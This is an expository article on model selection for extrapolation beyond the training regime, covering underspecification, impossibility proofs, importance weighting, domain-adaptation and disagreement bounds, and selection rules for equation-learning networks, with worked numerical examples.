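# Choosing among trained models for extrapolation without labelled data from the target regime

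## Why models that fit equally well can disagree outside the data

Model selection, in statistics and machine learning, means picking one of several trained models to use. The models may differ in type, size, training settings, or only in the random numbers used to start training. The usual method is to set aside part of the labelled data (inputs paired with correct answers) before training, then measure each model's error on it and keep the model with the lowest error. This works well when later inputs resemble the existing data, but it gives much less assurance when the model must predict for a range of inputs, or a source of data, with no labelled examples.

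Models are often applied outside the range of their training data. Martius and Lampert (*Extrapolation and learning equations*, 2016) describe a robot arm that is trained on data from a limited range of joint angles or speeds and later runs outside its specifications. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, 2026) point out that biologists test a model on known families of chemical compounds and then apply it to new ones. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, 2026) use data from one phase of a physical system to predict its properties in another. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) sets a boundary in storm duration and peak intensity and withholds from training all 96 storm windows beyond it, including Hurricane Harvey's.

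### Regimes, ranges and domains

The *training regime* is the range of inputs, or the set of data sources, that the labelled data come from. The *target regime* is the range or source outside the training regime where the chosen model will have to work. *Extrapolation* is prediction in the target regime, and *interpolation* is prediction inside the training regime.

Some boundaries between the two are numeric, such as the robot arm's speed. Others separate *domains*, which are groups of data with a common origin. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) describes two examples from WILDS, a collection of datasets for testing models under real-world changes in the data. The domains are five hospitals in Camelyon17, a set of images for detecting tumours, and 324 camera locations in iWildCam, a set of animal photographs. A model trained on four hospitals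 and used in the fifth is extrapolating, even if every pixel value in the fifth hospital's images also appears in the training images.

An older, geometric definition counts a prediction as interpolation when the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. With one or two input variables, this agrees well with ordinary usage. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, explain why it breaks down for images. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. When the number of input variables d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. At d = 100 that is about eleven trillion points, and even a small colour photograph has thousands of variables. Under the geometric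 definition, nearly every prediction about an image is therefore extrapolation, including those that models easily get right, so the term no longer distinguishes the hard cases. Defining the boundary by range or by domain avoids this problem.

### What the data leave open

If a model fits perfectly throughout the training regime, adding any function that is zero there produces another model that fits equally well. The added function can take any value in the target regime, so the new model can too. The training data alone therefore do not determine the model's values in the target regime, which is why Wei and colleagues call extrapolation to a separate region ill-posed unless one restricts the class of functions.

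How much two functions that agree throughout the training regime can differ outside it depends on the class they come from. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures this as the largest possible gap between two such functions within a distance δ of the regime's edge. For straight lines the gap is zero, because a line's values on any interval determine it everywhere. For functions whose steepness never exceeds L, the gap is 2Lδ, because one function can rise from the edge at the maximum rate while the other falls at the same rate. For functions known only to be monotone (always rising, say), the gap has no limit.

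A trained model still gives a definite prediction outside the training data, and that prediction comes from the way the model is built. Shen and Meinshausen illustrate this with data from a cubic curve on the interval [−2, 2]. Beyond that interval, a linear model continues as a straight line. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, repeats roughly the value it had at the edge. A neural network fits the training data almost perfectly and then continues in an arbitrary way. Its continuation can still have a pattern, but one that comes from the network. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that networks built from the ReLU function (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero) soon turn into straight lines along any direction outward from the origin. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026)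 notes that flexible models assume almost nothing about the process that generated the data. This does little harm where data are dense but leaves predictions unconstrained elsewhere.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models with about the same error on held-out data from the training regime. Incidental choices, such as the random seed, determine which of these models it returns. They distinguish this from a conflict between the training and target regimes, where validation favours the wrong model instead of failing to separate the candidates. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink. A model that uses the ink as a clue can score better on validation pictures that include these marks than a model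 that ignores it, but do worse on patients whose skin no doctor has marked yet.

### A cosine and its series

Martius and Lampert, whose equation learner is a neural network that yields formulas, mention a pair of candidates simple enough to check by hand. One is cos(x). The other is the start of its power series:

p(x) = 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24

Suppose the true function is cos(x), the training regime is [−1, 1], and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Consider two candidate models, cos(x) itself and its Taylor polynomial 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24. The first term missing from the polynomial is −x⁶/720, so the candidates differ by about x⁶/720 when x is not too large. This gap is at most about 0.0014 in the training regime, well below the noise, but it grows quickly outside that regime.

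| x | cos(x) | p(x) | Gap | Gap divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5403 | 0.5417 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.0707 | 0.0859 | 0.0152 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.4161 | −0.3333 | 0.0828 | 8.3 |
| 3 | −0.9900 | −0.1250 | 0.8650 | 86 |

On fresh points spread evenly over [−1, 1], the cosine's expected mean squared error is the variance of the noise, 0.0001. The series' expected error is 0.14 percent higher, because it also includes the average squared gap between the two functions, about 0.00000014. With 200 points, chance alone moves each measured error by around 10 percent.

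That overstates the difficulty somewhat, because the same noise enters both errors and largely cancels in their difference. If d is the gap at some point and ε the noise there, the squared error of the series minus that of the cosine is d² − 2εd. The mean of this difference is the average of d². Its standard deviation is about 2 × 0.01 × 0.00038, where 0.01 is the standard deviation of the noise and 0.00038 is the root-mean-square gap. This is roughly fifty times the mean. Averaging over n points divides the standard deviation by √n, so the cosine has the lower average squared error with probability Φ(0.019√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 61 percent with 200 points and 73 percent with 1,000, and it takes about 7,500 points to reach 95 percent. No other test on the same measurements would do better, because comparing squared errors is optimal when the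 noise is normal and the two candidates are fixed and equally plausible.

The quartic 0.99996 − 0.49924x² + 0.03963x⁴ fits the cosine more closely than the textbook series does, staying within about 0.00004 of it on the whole interval. Telling this quartic from the cosine with the same confidence would take more than a million points. At x = 3, the quartic gives −0.28.

A single labelled measurement at x = 2 distinguishes the cosine from the series with almost no risk of error, because the gap there is eight times the noise. Statisticians use the same fact when they design experiments to discriminate between rival formulas. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) studies a criterion from Atkinson and Fedorov, in which one model is held fixed and the measurements are placed to maximise the deviation that remains after the rival's parameters are adjusted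 to bring it as close as possible. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) cites early work by Stigler and Studden on pairs of polynomial models in which one contains the other.

Knowledge about the quantity can also help choose between the cosine and the series. If the quantity is known never to exceed 1, the series can be ruled out, since p(x) passes 1 at about x = 3.5 and keeps growing. Preferring the shorter formula also selects the cosine, as Martius and Lampert intend, but this depends on believing that the true formula is short and on counting the cosine as one symbol.

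Models that fit equally well can disagree outside the data even when they all have the right form. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. It has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 1.1 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.1 per day. But the model predicts that the ten-day illness peaks with about 15 percent of the population infected at once, and the one-day illness with about 0.4 percent. Modellers narrow down the parameters with other information, such as the course of the infection in patients (for D) and how often people meet (for β).

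### Choosing a model and estimating its error

The *candidate pool* is the set of trained models to choose from, and a *selection rule* is a procedure for choosing one of them using measurements of the models. The usual rule is *source validation*, which picks the candidate with the lowest loss on held-out labelled data from the training regime. Any rule that uses no target labels relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of error in the target regime, such as validation loss or the length of a formula.

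*Oracle selection* chooses a model using labelled data from the target regime. Researchers can do this in a benchmark, where they have the target labels and hide them, and they can compare other selection rules against the result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, limited oracle selection to 20 queries per algorithm, because with unlimited access one could train on the target data.

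Deciding whether a forecasting tool is worth its price requires knowing how large its error is, but choosing between two tools requires knowing only which error is smaller. *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (Wager, 2019) makes this distinction and shows that the order can be much easier to find than the values because, as in the cosine calculation, noise common to both candidates cancels in the difference. The argument concerns new data from the training regime. In another regime, every candidate's error may be ten times larger while their order stays the same. Source validation then still picks the best model, though it badly underestimates the error. The order may also change even if the errors rise only a little.

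Selection depends on how closely the candidates' ranking on validation data matches their ranking in the target regime. Nagarsekar and colleagues measure this by *rank transfer*, the Spearman rank correlation between the candidates' validation losses and their losses in the target regime. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

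*Regret* is the target error of the chosen model minus that of the best model in the pool. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) note in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* that it can be computed only when benchmarking, since it requires the true labels. Higher rank transfer does not always mean lower regret. For example, if source validation swaps the best two of five candidates and orders the rest correctly, rank transfer is 0.9, but regret is the difference in target error between those two, which may be large. If source validation puts the best candidate first and reverses the other four, rank transfer and regret are both 0. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* for judging selection rules by regret on these grounds, since in practice people deploy one model, not a ranking.

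A proxy may also mislead even when it tracks a quantity close to the right one. Nagarsekar and colleagues give the example of the generalisation gap, the rise in loss from the training data to the target regime. A model whose loss rises from 0.5 to 0.6 has a smaller gap than one whose loss rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but it is the worse choice because its loss in the target regime is higher.

### Four states of knowledge

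Model selection needs assumptions about how the target data relate to the training data, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress. How much the person choosing must assume depends on what information they have.

Without any data from the target regime, a selection rule can use only the training data and the candidate models. It can compare candidates by source validation, *domain hold-out* (scoring a configuration on a training domain left out when the model was fitted), measures of complexity such as the number of parameters or symbols, or properties of the trained network. Proofs establish what no rule can guarantee in this setting. Experiments with a known equation, and benchmarks that hide a domain or the edge of a range, test how well the rules work in particular cases.

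Prior knowledge can be a physical law, a bound or a verbal description. Wei and colleagues use Landau's theory of phase transitions, which treats the free energy near a continuous transition as a low-order polynomial and so gives a reason to restrict the candidates. Kwon and colleagues choose among models that match images with text, without using any images from the new task. They rely on a description of the task, the names of its categories and the candidates' scores on earlier tasks. The relevant studies are proofs that assume a stated class of functions, and experiments in which the researcher knows the true equation and can supply or withhold the right building blocks.

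A new hospital may have thousands of scans but no diagnoses yet. With **unlabelled inputs** like these, one can run every candidate and see where the predictions differ. For the cosine and its series, knowing that the inputs will lie near x = 3 reveals a disagreement of almost 0.87, but not which candidate is right. To choose between candidates using unlabelled inputs, one has to assume that accuracy is related to something observable, such as a model's confidence or its agreement with other models. Studies that correlate such signals with target accuracy across many trained models test that assumption, as do benchmarks in domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that assumes unlabelled target data are available during training.

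A few labelled points from the target regime change the problem, because the part of the regime they cover is no longer unseen. One point was enough for the cosine. When the pool is larger or labelling requires an expert's time, one has to choose which inputs to label. Research on experimental design and active model selection addresses this choice. Kay and colleagues' method requests one label at a time, each time for the input expected to be most informative about which candidate is best. A procedure for estimating a single model's loss would often select different inputs.

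## What can be proved without target labels

No selection rule can guarantee a good choice without either labelled data from the target regime or an assumption about how that regime relates to the training data. The proof needs only two candidate models. Other theorems show what a particular assumption, such as a limit on how sharply the true function can bend, implies for the target error.

### Two candidates and two possible truths

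Suppose models A and B classify scans as healthy or diseased. They agree on every scan from the training regime but disagree on a share d of the scans from the target regime. Two possible worlds have the same training data and unlabelled target scans, and differ only in the labels of the target scans on which the models disagree. A is right on all of those scans in world 1, and B is right on all of them in world 2.

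A deterministic selection rule receives the same data in both worlds, so it picks the same model in both. That model has zero regret in one world (world 1 for A, world 2 for B) and regret d in the other. If the models disagree on 20 percent of target scans, any such rule will, in one of the worlds, choose a model whose error rate is 20 percentage points higher than the other model's.

Randomising can at best halve the worst-case expected regret. A rule that picks A with probability q has an expected regret of (1 − q)d in world 1 and qd in world 2. The larger of these is at least d/2, which a fair coin toss achieves. If the two worlds are equally likely, every rule has an average regret of d/2.

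More data of the same kind do not help either. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of the result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. Even with randomisation and unlimited unlabelled target inputs, any rule that reliably covers every class in both of their worlds must return needlessly large sets in one of them. *ExpEvolve* (2026) considers an agent that designs each experiment in the training regime from the results so far. If every experiment has the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, then by induction over the rounds, the agent's whole record has the same distribution in both, and so does its final choice.

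Source data can fail to identify the better candidate even when the candidates differ slightly on it. If the cosine and its series are equally plausible beforehand, even the best test on 200 noisy measurements from [−1, 1] picks the wrong formula 39 percent of the time. If the target inputs all lie at x = 3, a wrong pick adds 0.865², or about 0.75, to the mean squared error. Every selection rule therefore has an expected regret of at least 0.39 × 0.75, or about 0.29, under at least one of the two formulas.

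### Predicting accuracy and choosing a model

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a related result about estimating the accuracy of a single model. They assume full knowledge of the distribution of labelled training data and the distribution of target inputs. This knowledge, plus any further assumptions, is enough to determine the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if it allows only one possible p(y | x) in the target regime, where p(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x.

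If only one possible set of target label probabilities remains, averaging a model's probability of being correct over the target inputs gives its accuracy. If two remain, one can build a classifier that answers 0 wherever the first set gives label 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier's error is higher under the first set than under the second, but the available data are the same under both, so they cannot determine its error.

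That theorem covers every possible classifier, but selection involves only the candidates in the pool. If they all agree on the inputs whose labels are in doubt, one can still find the best candidate without knowing its accuracy. To choose between two classifiers, A and B, when there are two possible labels, it is enough to know whether A is right on more than half of the target inputs where they disagree.

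An assumption about errors can also leave very little to learn from target labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) studies how to choose among "supervisors", models whose answers serve as training labels for a student model. It assumes that each supervisor's errors are uncorrelated with the predictions of the other supervisors' students. With at least three supervisors, unlabelled data then determine every comparison except for one unknown number. A single suitable average involving the true labels would provide that number.

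Two common assumptions about how the data change can lead to opposite choices of model. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but p(y | x), the distribution of labels for each input, stays the same. Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes but p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each label, stays the same. Garg and colleagues use two overlapping normal distributions to show that the same data can fit both assumptions. A medical test gives a simpler example. In the training hospital, half the patients are ill, and the test is positive for 80 percent of the ill and 20 percent of the healthy. In a new hospital, 26 percent of patients test positive.

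| In the new hospital | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 35.6% | 10% |
| Error of "ill if the test is positive" | 20% | 20% |
| Error of "always healthy" | 35.6% | 10% |

Under covariate shift, a positive test still means an 80 percent chance of illness, so following the test is better. Under label shift, the illness has become rarer and a positive test means only a 31 percent chance, so calling everyone healthy makes fewer mistakes. More unlabelled test results would not show which assumption is right.

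### Importance weighting

If covariate shift holds, labelled training data can stand in for target data after reweighting. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, give the derivation. The target risk of a model h, meaning its expected loss there, is the integral of its loss ℓ over the target distribution:

R_target(h) = ∫ Σ_y ℓ(h(x), y) p_target(x, y) dx

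Multiplying and dividing by p_source(x, y) turns this into an average over the training regime, in which each loss carries the weight p_target(x, y) / p_source(x, y). Both joint probabilities contain the same factor p(y | x), which cancels:

R_target(h) = E_source[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)], where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

In practice, one estimates w from unlabelled inputs and averages the weighted losses over the validation set. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the cross-validation version of this method to Sugiyama and colleagues.

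Suppose 90 percent of the validation scans come from adults and 10 percent from children, while the new hospital sees equal numbers of each. Model A errs on 5 percent of adults and 30 percent of children, and model B errs on 10 percent of adults and 12 percent of children. A has the lower error on the source validation set, at 7.5 percent against 10.2 percent for B. Importance weighting counts each adult 0.56 times and each child 5 times, which gives errors of 17.5 percent for A and 11 percent for B and so favours B.

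If the validation set contains no children, reweighting cannot account for errors on them, and the weighted average includes only the adult half of the target risk. If the two regimes do not overlap at all, p_target is zero at every labelled point, so every weight is zero and all candidates score the same. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) rule out reweighting for this reason in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*. They extend Martius and Lampert's equation learner, and typically train it on inputs between −1 and 1 and test it on inputs beyond that range, out to ±2. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), such gaps in coverage are typical of many high-dimensional problems.

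Even with complete overlap, the estimate may be too noisy to use. Kouw and Loog show that with n labelled points its variance is

(1/n) (E_target[w ℓ²] − R_target²)

With the same number of labelled target points, the expression would be the same but without the w. In Kouw and Loog's example, the inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.75 in the training regime and 1 in the target regime. A training point at x = 0 has weight 0.75, and a rare one at x = 3 has weight 25. The average of w over the target regime is about 1.6, which is tolerable. But if the training inputs had a standard deviation below about 0.71, the variance would be infinite for ordinary losses such as squared error, even though both distributions cover the whole line.

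Small validation sets can also distort the choice of a model setting. Kouw and Loog simulated 10,000 sets of two points each. About two thirds of the risk estimates were too low, offset by fewer that were much too high. The resulting distortion had nearly disappeared at 32 points per set.

With more input variables, the weights become more extreme. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that weighted cross-validation is almost unbiased in theory but that its variance can rise sharply with the number of variables. If ten independent variables all differed as in Kouw and Loog's example, the average weight would be 1.6 to the tenth power, or roughly 100. A thousand labelled points would be worth only about ten from the target regime.

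Medical records contain outcomes only for patients whom doctors decided to test. To correct for this, Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, also divide each weight by the probability that a patient with those recorded features received a test. Their method requires p_target/p_source to stay below a fixed limit everywhere, which is a stronger condition than overlap. Their estimator also corrects for errors in the estimated weights. On intensive care records, it tracked the true target risk more closely than methods that corrected only for the shift between source and target or only for selective testing.

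### A bound from the distance between regimes

A different approach asks how far a model's error can rise between the two regimes, without requiring p(y | x) to stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the best-known bound of this kind. For every classifier h in a class H with two possible labels, and leaving sampling error aside,

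ε_target(h) ≤ ε_source(h) + ½ d(source, target) + λ

Here ε_source(h) is the fraction of training-regime inputs that h misclassifies. The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees in the training regime and how often it disagrees in the target regime. One can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier h* in H achieves.

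The proof compares h with h*. In the target regime, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher than in the training regime. In the training regime, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_source(h) + ε_source(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound. With a source error of 0.05, ½d = 0.10 and λ = 0.06, the target error is at most 0.21.

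An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once its right-hand side reaches 1. This happens when two classifiers in H agree on all training inputs and disagree on all target inputs, which makes ½d equal to 1. Flexible classes often contain such a pair when the regimes are far apart. Sahoo and colleagues call the bound inapplicable or vacuous for their disjoint training and target ranges.

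The full theorem also adds a sampling-error term that grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of only 10, with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each regime and 95 percent confidence, that term alone is about 0.57, which is more than the error of 0.5 from tossing a coin.

The other obstacle is λ, which includes a target error and so cannot be measured without target labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which λ is large even though everything observable looks fine. The training inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny step and are all labelled 0, while the target inputs lie at even multiples and are all labelled 1. The candidates answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds trivially because the regimes share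 no inputs, and d is almost zero because every interval contains nearly the same share of the training inputs as of the target inputs. One cut-off is perfect in the training regime and another is perfect in the target regime, but none does well in both, so λ is close to 1. The paper also proves that no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed under either covariate shift with a small d or covariate shift with a small λ.

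When the candidates come from one class, d and λ are the same for all of them, and only ε_source(h) differs. Ranking them by the bound is therefore the same as ranking them by source error. At best, the theorem gives a reason to trust source validation when the regimes are close and some classifier is good in both.

### Limits on slope and curvature

For numerical predictions, smoothness can restrict what happens beyond the edge of the data. Suppose that at the edge the true function has value 1 and slope 0.5, and that its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, never exceeds 1 in size. By Taylor's theorem, its value at distance t beyond the edge lies within

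1 + 0.5t ± t²/2

At t = 0.5, this gives 1.25 ± 0.125. A candidate that predicts 1.6 there must be wrong, but candidates that predict 1.2 or 1.3 remain possible. At t = 2, the range is 2 ± 2, which excludes very little.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take the limit on the second derivative from the training regime. They assume that, in every direction, the function's derivatives of a chosen order are no more extreme outside the observed range than within it. Their method computes a Taylor range from every observed starting point and keeps the tightest lower and upper limits. They prove that the true function stays within these limits if the assumption holds, and that, on a bounded region, functions satisfying the assumption come arbitrarily close to each limit.

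The assumption fails for the cosine. On [−1, 1], its second derivative lies between −1 and −0.54, so Pfister and Bühlmann's second-order bounds put its value at x = 2 between −0.80 and −0.57. The true value is −0.42, because the cosine starts to bend the other way beyond π/2, and nothing in the training regime reveals this. Anyone who applied these bounds would reject the correct formula. If it were known from another source that the second derivative always lies between −1 and 1, the range at x = 2 would be −0.80 to 0.20. That range contains both the true value and the series' prediction of −0.33, so it rules out neither.

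Slope and curvature at the edge can also be used to re-rank formulas, as Fall and Gaba (2026) do in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*.

### A known class of functions

A much stronger assumption is that the true function belongs to a known family whose members can be distinguished using the training data. Pfister and Bühlmann give linear and periodic functions as examples. If the true function repeats with a known period and the training data cover one full period, prediction is as accurate a hundred periods away as it is nearby. If the period has to be estimated, a small error in the estimate shifts the predictions further with each repetition.

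Sahoo and colleagues rely on a much wider family, the analytic functions, which equal their power series around each point. Two analytic functions that agree exactly on an interval agree everywhere, so perfect data on [−1, 1] would determine the true function. But the cosine and its quartic series are both analytic, and they differ by at most 0.0014 on that interval. Assuming that the true function is analytic therefore doesn't limit how far a nearly perfect fit on the interval can be from it elsewhere.

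For polynomials, one can calculate the limit exactly. If two polynomials of degree at most n differ by at most ε on [−1, 1], they can differ by up to ε T_n(3) at x = 3, where T_n is the nth Chebyshev polynomial. The factor T_n(3) is 3 for straight lines, 577 for quartics and about 22.6 million for degree 10, so a gap of 0.001 in the training regime can grow to 0.003, 0.58 or 22,600. Knowing that the true function is a polynomial helps a great deal if its degree is low and the data are precise, but very little if the degree may be as high as ten.

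### The disagreement bound

For neural networks, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace the comparison of all pairs of classifiers with a search for one rival to the model in question. The *disagreement discrepancy* between a model h and another classifier h′ is their rate of disagreement in the target regime minus their rate in the training regime:

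Δ(h, h′) = ε_target(h, h′) − ε_source(h, h′)

If y* denotes the true labels, then the target error of h is exactly ε_source(h) + Δ(h, y*), because disagreeing with the truth is the same as being wrong. The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a *critic*, a classifier that tries to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic is a linear function of features that the network has already learned, or of its final scores for each class. They assume that the critic's discrepancy with h is at least as large as the truth's. If so, with probability at least 1 − δ,

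ε_target(h) ≤ ε̂_source(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

The hats mark measured values, and n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs. Suppose h errs on 5 percent of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 percent of source inputs and 25 percent of target inputs. With 5,000 inputs from each regime and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 + 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.32. Some of Rosenfeld and Garg's test sets have as few as 68 images, which makes the last term at least 0.18.

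Because the discrepancy depends on h, this bound can change the order of the candidates, but it may leave models A and B from the example tied. If both are simple enough to serve as critics, each has discrepancy d with the other, so the bound allows for either being wrong. If only B is simple enough, B counts as evidence against A but not the other way round, which favours B. The choice then rests on a preference for simple explanations. Rosenfeld and Garg openly defend this preference, citing earlier experiments in which simple functions of learned features were accurate under large shifts.

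The model with the smaller upper bound on its error does not necessarily have the smaller error. If model A's error is at most 0.30 and model B's is at most 0.25, their actual errors may still be 0.10 and 0.24.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. For networks trained in the ordinary way or with most adaptation methods, it held in 99 percent of cases when the critic used class scores and in every case when the critic used the full features. Four methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence avoided overestimating it in only 12 to 30 percent of cases. However, the bound differed from the true error by an average of 15 percentage points with class scores and 28 with full features, compared with 7 to 11 for the confidence methods.

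The critic based on class scores did worse, at 75 percent, on networks trained by domain-adversarial methods. These methods favour features that make the two regimes hard to tell apart. A critic that agrees with h in one regime and disagrees in the other could be used to tell them apart, so the training removes the features the critic depends on, whether or not h is accurate.

Training the critic is a weak point. The number of disagreements has no useful gradient, so Rosenfeld and Garg optimise a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that even perfect optimisation of this substitute can miss the largest discrepancy, which may make the bound too low. Their replacement avoids this flaw and found a larger discrepancy in almost 80 percent of the cases they tried.

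### Which assumptions the data can test

A proof can identify the assumption that a selection rule needs, but not whether the assumption holds in a given case. Data can sometimes help with part of that question. Unlabelled inputs show whether the training regime covers the target regime, which importance weighting requires, but not whether p(y | x) has stayed the same. Ulichney and Coston list the stability of p(y | x) among the assumptions that their data cannot test directly. Labelled training data can reveal that a function is not a straight line within the observed range, but if the function looks straight there, the data cannot show that it remains straight beyond that range.

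Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption about the critic is equivalent to the bound they derive from it. The main reason to believe the assumption for a new dataset is therefore that the bound held on earlier ones. They point out that other methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data depend on past experiments in the same way. For a new hospital, comparing its scans with the old ones can show whether the old scans cover the same range of patients, but diagnoses are needed to find out whether similar scans still indicate the same disease.

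## Experiments where the true equation is known

Researchers can test a selection rule on an equation they know. They generate noisy data from part of its range, train a pool of candidates, apply the rule, and measure the chosen model's error outside that range, where the equation gives the right answers. If the candidates are formulas, they can also check whether the chosen one is the true equation. Martius and Lampert designed their equation learner, EQL, for this kind of problem, and several later studies build on it.

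### The equation learner

An ordinary neural network applies the same simple function in every hidden unit. In EQL, some units pass a number on unchanged, some take its sine, cosine or sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), and some multiply two numbers. Each input to a unit is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and the last layer outputs another weighted sum. For example, a sine unit in the first layer can compute sin(3x₁ + 1), and a multiplication unit in the second can multiply the result by x₂. If most of the weights are zero, the whole network is a short formula.

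Each multiplication unit takes only two inputs, so one hidden layer can produce polynomials of at most degree two, and two layers can reach degree four. Martius and Lampert wanted this limit because high-degree polynomials overfit easily, which makes them risky for extrapolation.

Training minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, a penalty that pushes weights to zero. If the penalty applies from the start, weights that need to change sign tend to get stuck at zero. It also shrinks the weights that survive, so the predictions come out too small. Martius and Lampert therefore apply it only between 25 and 95 percent of the way through training. After that, weights smaller than 0.001 in size stay at zero while the others settle at the values that fit best. Repeating the training with different values of λ and different numbers of units or layers produces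 the candidate pool.

Martius and Lampert considered hold-out validation and cross-validation "not optimal" for choosing from this pool. Both measure interpolation, whereas a network extrapolates well only if it has found the right formula. *Informed Equation Learning* (Werner, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an extended version of EQL. A formula that was too simple had a high validation error, so validation would have rejected it. One that was too complex had a validation error at the level of the noise but failed outside the training range. Martius and Lampert also selected for simplicity, reasoning that the simplest formula that explains the data well is most likely the right one.

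### Ranks and scaled scores

The 2016 rule measures complexity by the number of active hidden units. A unit counts as active if the size of its incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weights exceeds 0.01, a threshold that Martius and Lampert call arbitrary. The rule ranks all candidates twice, once by validation error (rank r_v) and once by active units (rank r_s), and chooses the one with the smallest

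r_v² + r_s²

Sahoo and colleagues found that this often chose badly. Ranks ignore how large the differences in error are, and networks that perform practically the same still get different ranks. Their 2018 replacement keeps the same two quantities but scales each to run from 0 for the lowest value in the pool to 1 for the highest. With ṽ for the scaled validation error and s̃ for the scaled number of units, it minimises

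0.5 ṽ² + 0.5 s̃²

The two rules disagree on this made-up pool of four models:

| Model | Validation error | Active units | Sum of squared ranks | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0100 | 7 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 0.222 |
| B | 0.0101 | 9 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.0102 | 6 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.0500 | 3 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 0.500 |

The rank rule picks A, and the scaled rule picks C. C's error is only 2 percent higher than A's, but C ranks two places lower. On the scale from 0 to 1, the difference is just 0.005, so C's simpler formula outweighs it.

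Scaling also has a weakness, because the worst candidate sets the scale. Without D, the errors range only from 0.0100 to 0.0102, C's scaled error becomes 1, and the scaled rule switches to A. If the pool instead gains a failed training run with an error of 10 and eight active units, every other scaled error shrinks to almost zero. The scaled rule then picks D, whose error is five times A's. The rank rule picks A in all three pools. Anyone using scaled scores should therefore remove failed runs first.

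Sahoo and colleagues set the two weights by counting how many equations the rule identified correctly across all the datasets in their study. Applying the rule requires no target labels, but they tuned it on some of the equations they used to evaluate it. This probably matters little, since varying the weight on the error between 0.3 and 0.9 made no significant difference.

### Results without target labels

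In the pendulum experiment, the inputs are the angle x₁ and the angular velocity x₂, and the outputs are x₂/9.81 and −sin(x₁). Martius and Lampert trained on 1,000 points with both inputs between −2 and 2, and their far test set extended to ±4. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so a root-mean-square error near 0.01 is about as low as one can expect. EQL's average error over ten runs was 0.010 in the training range and 0.016 in the far range. An ordinary network's error rose from 0.014 to 0.364. One of the trained EQL networks gave the formulas 0.103x₂ and sin(−x₁), which nearly match the true equations.

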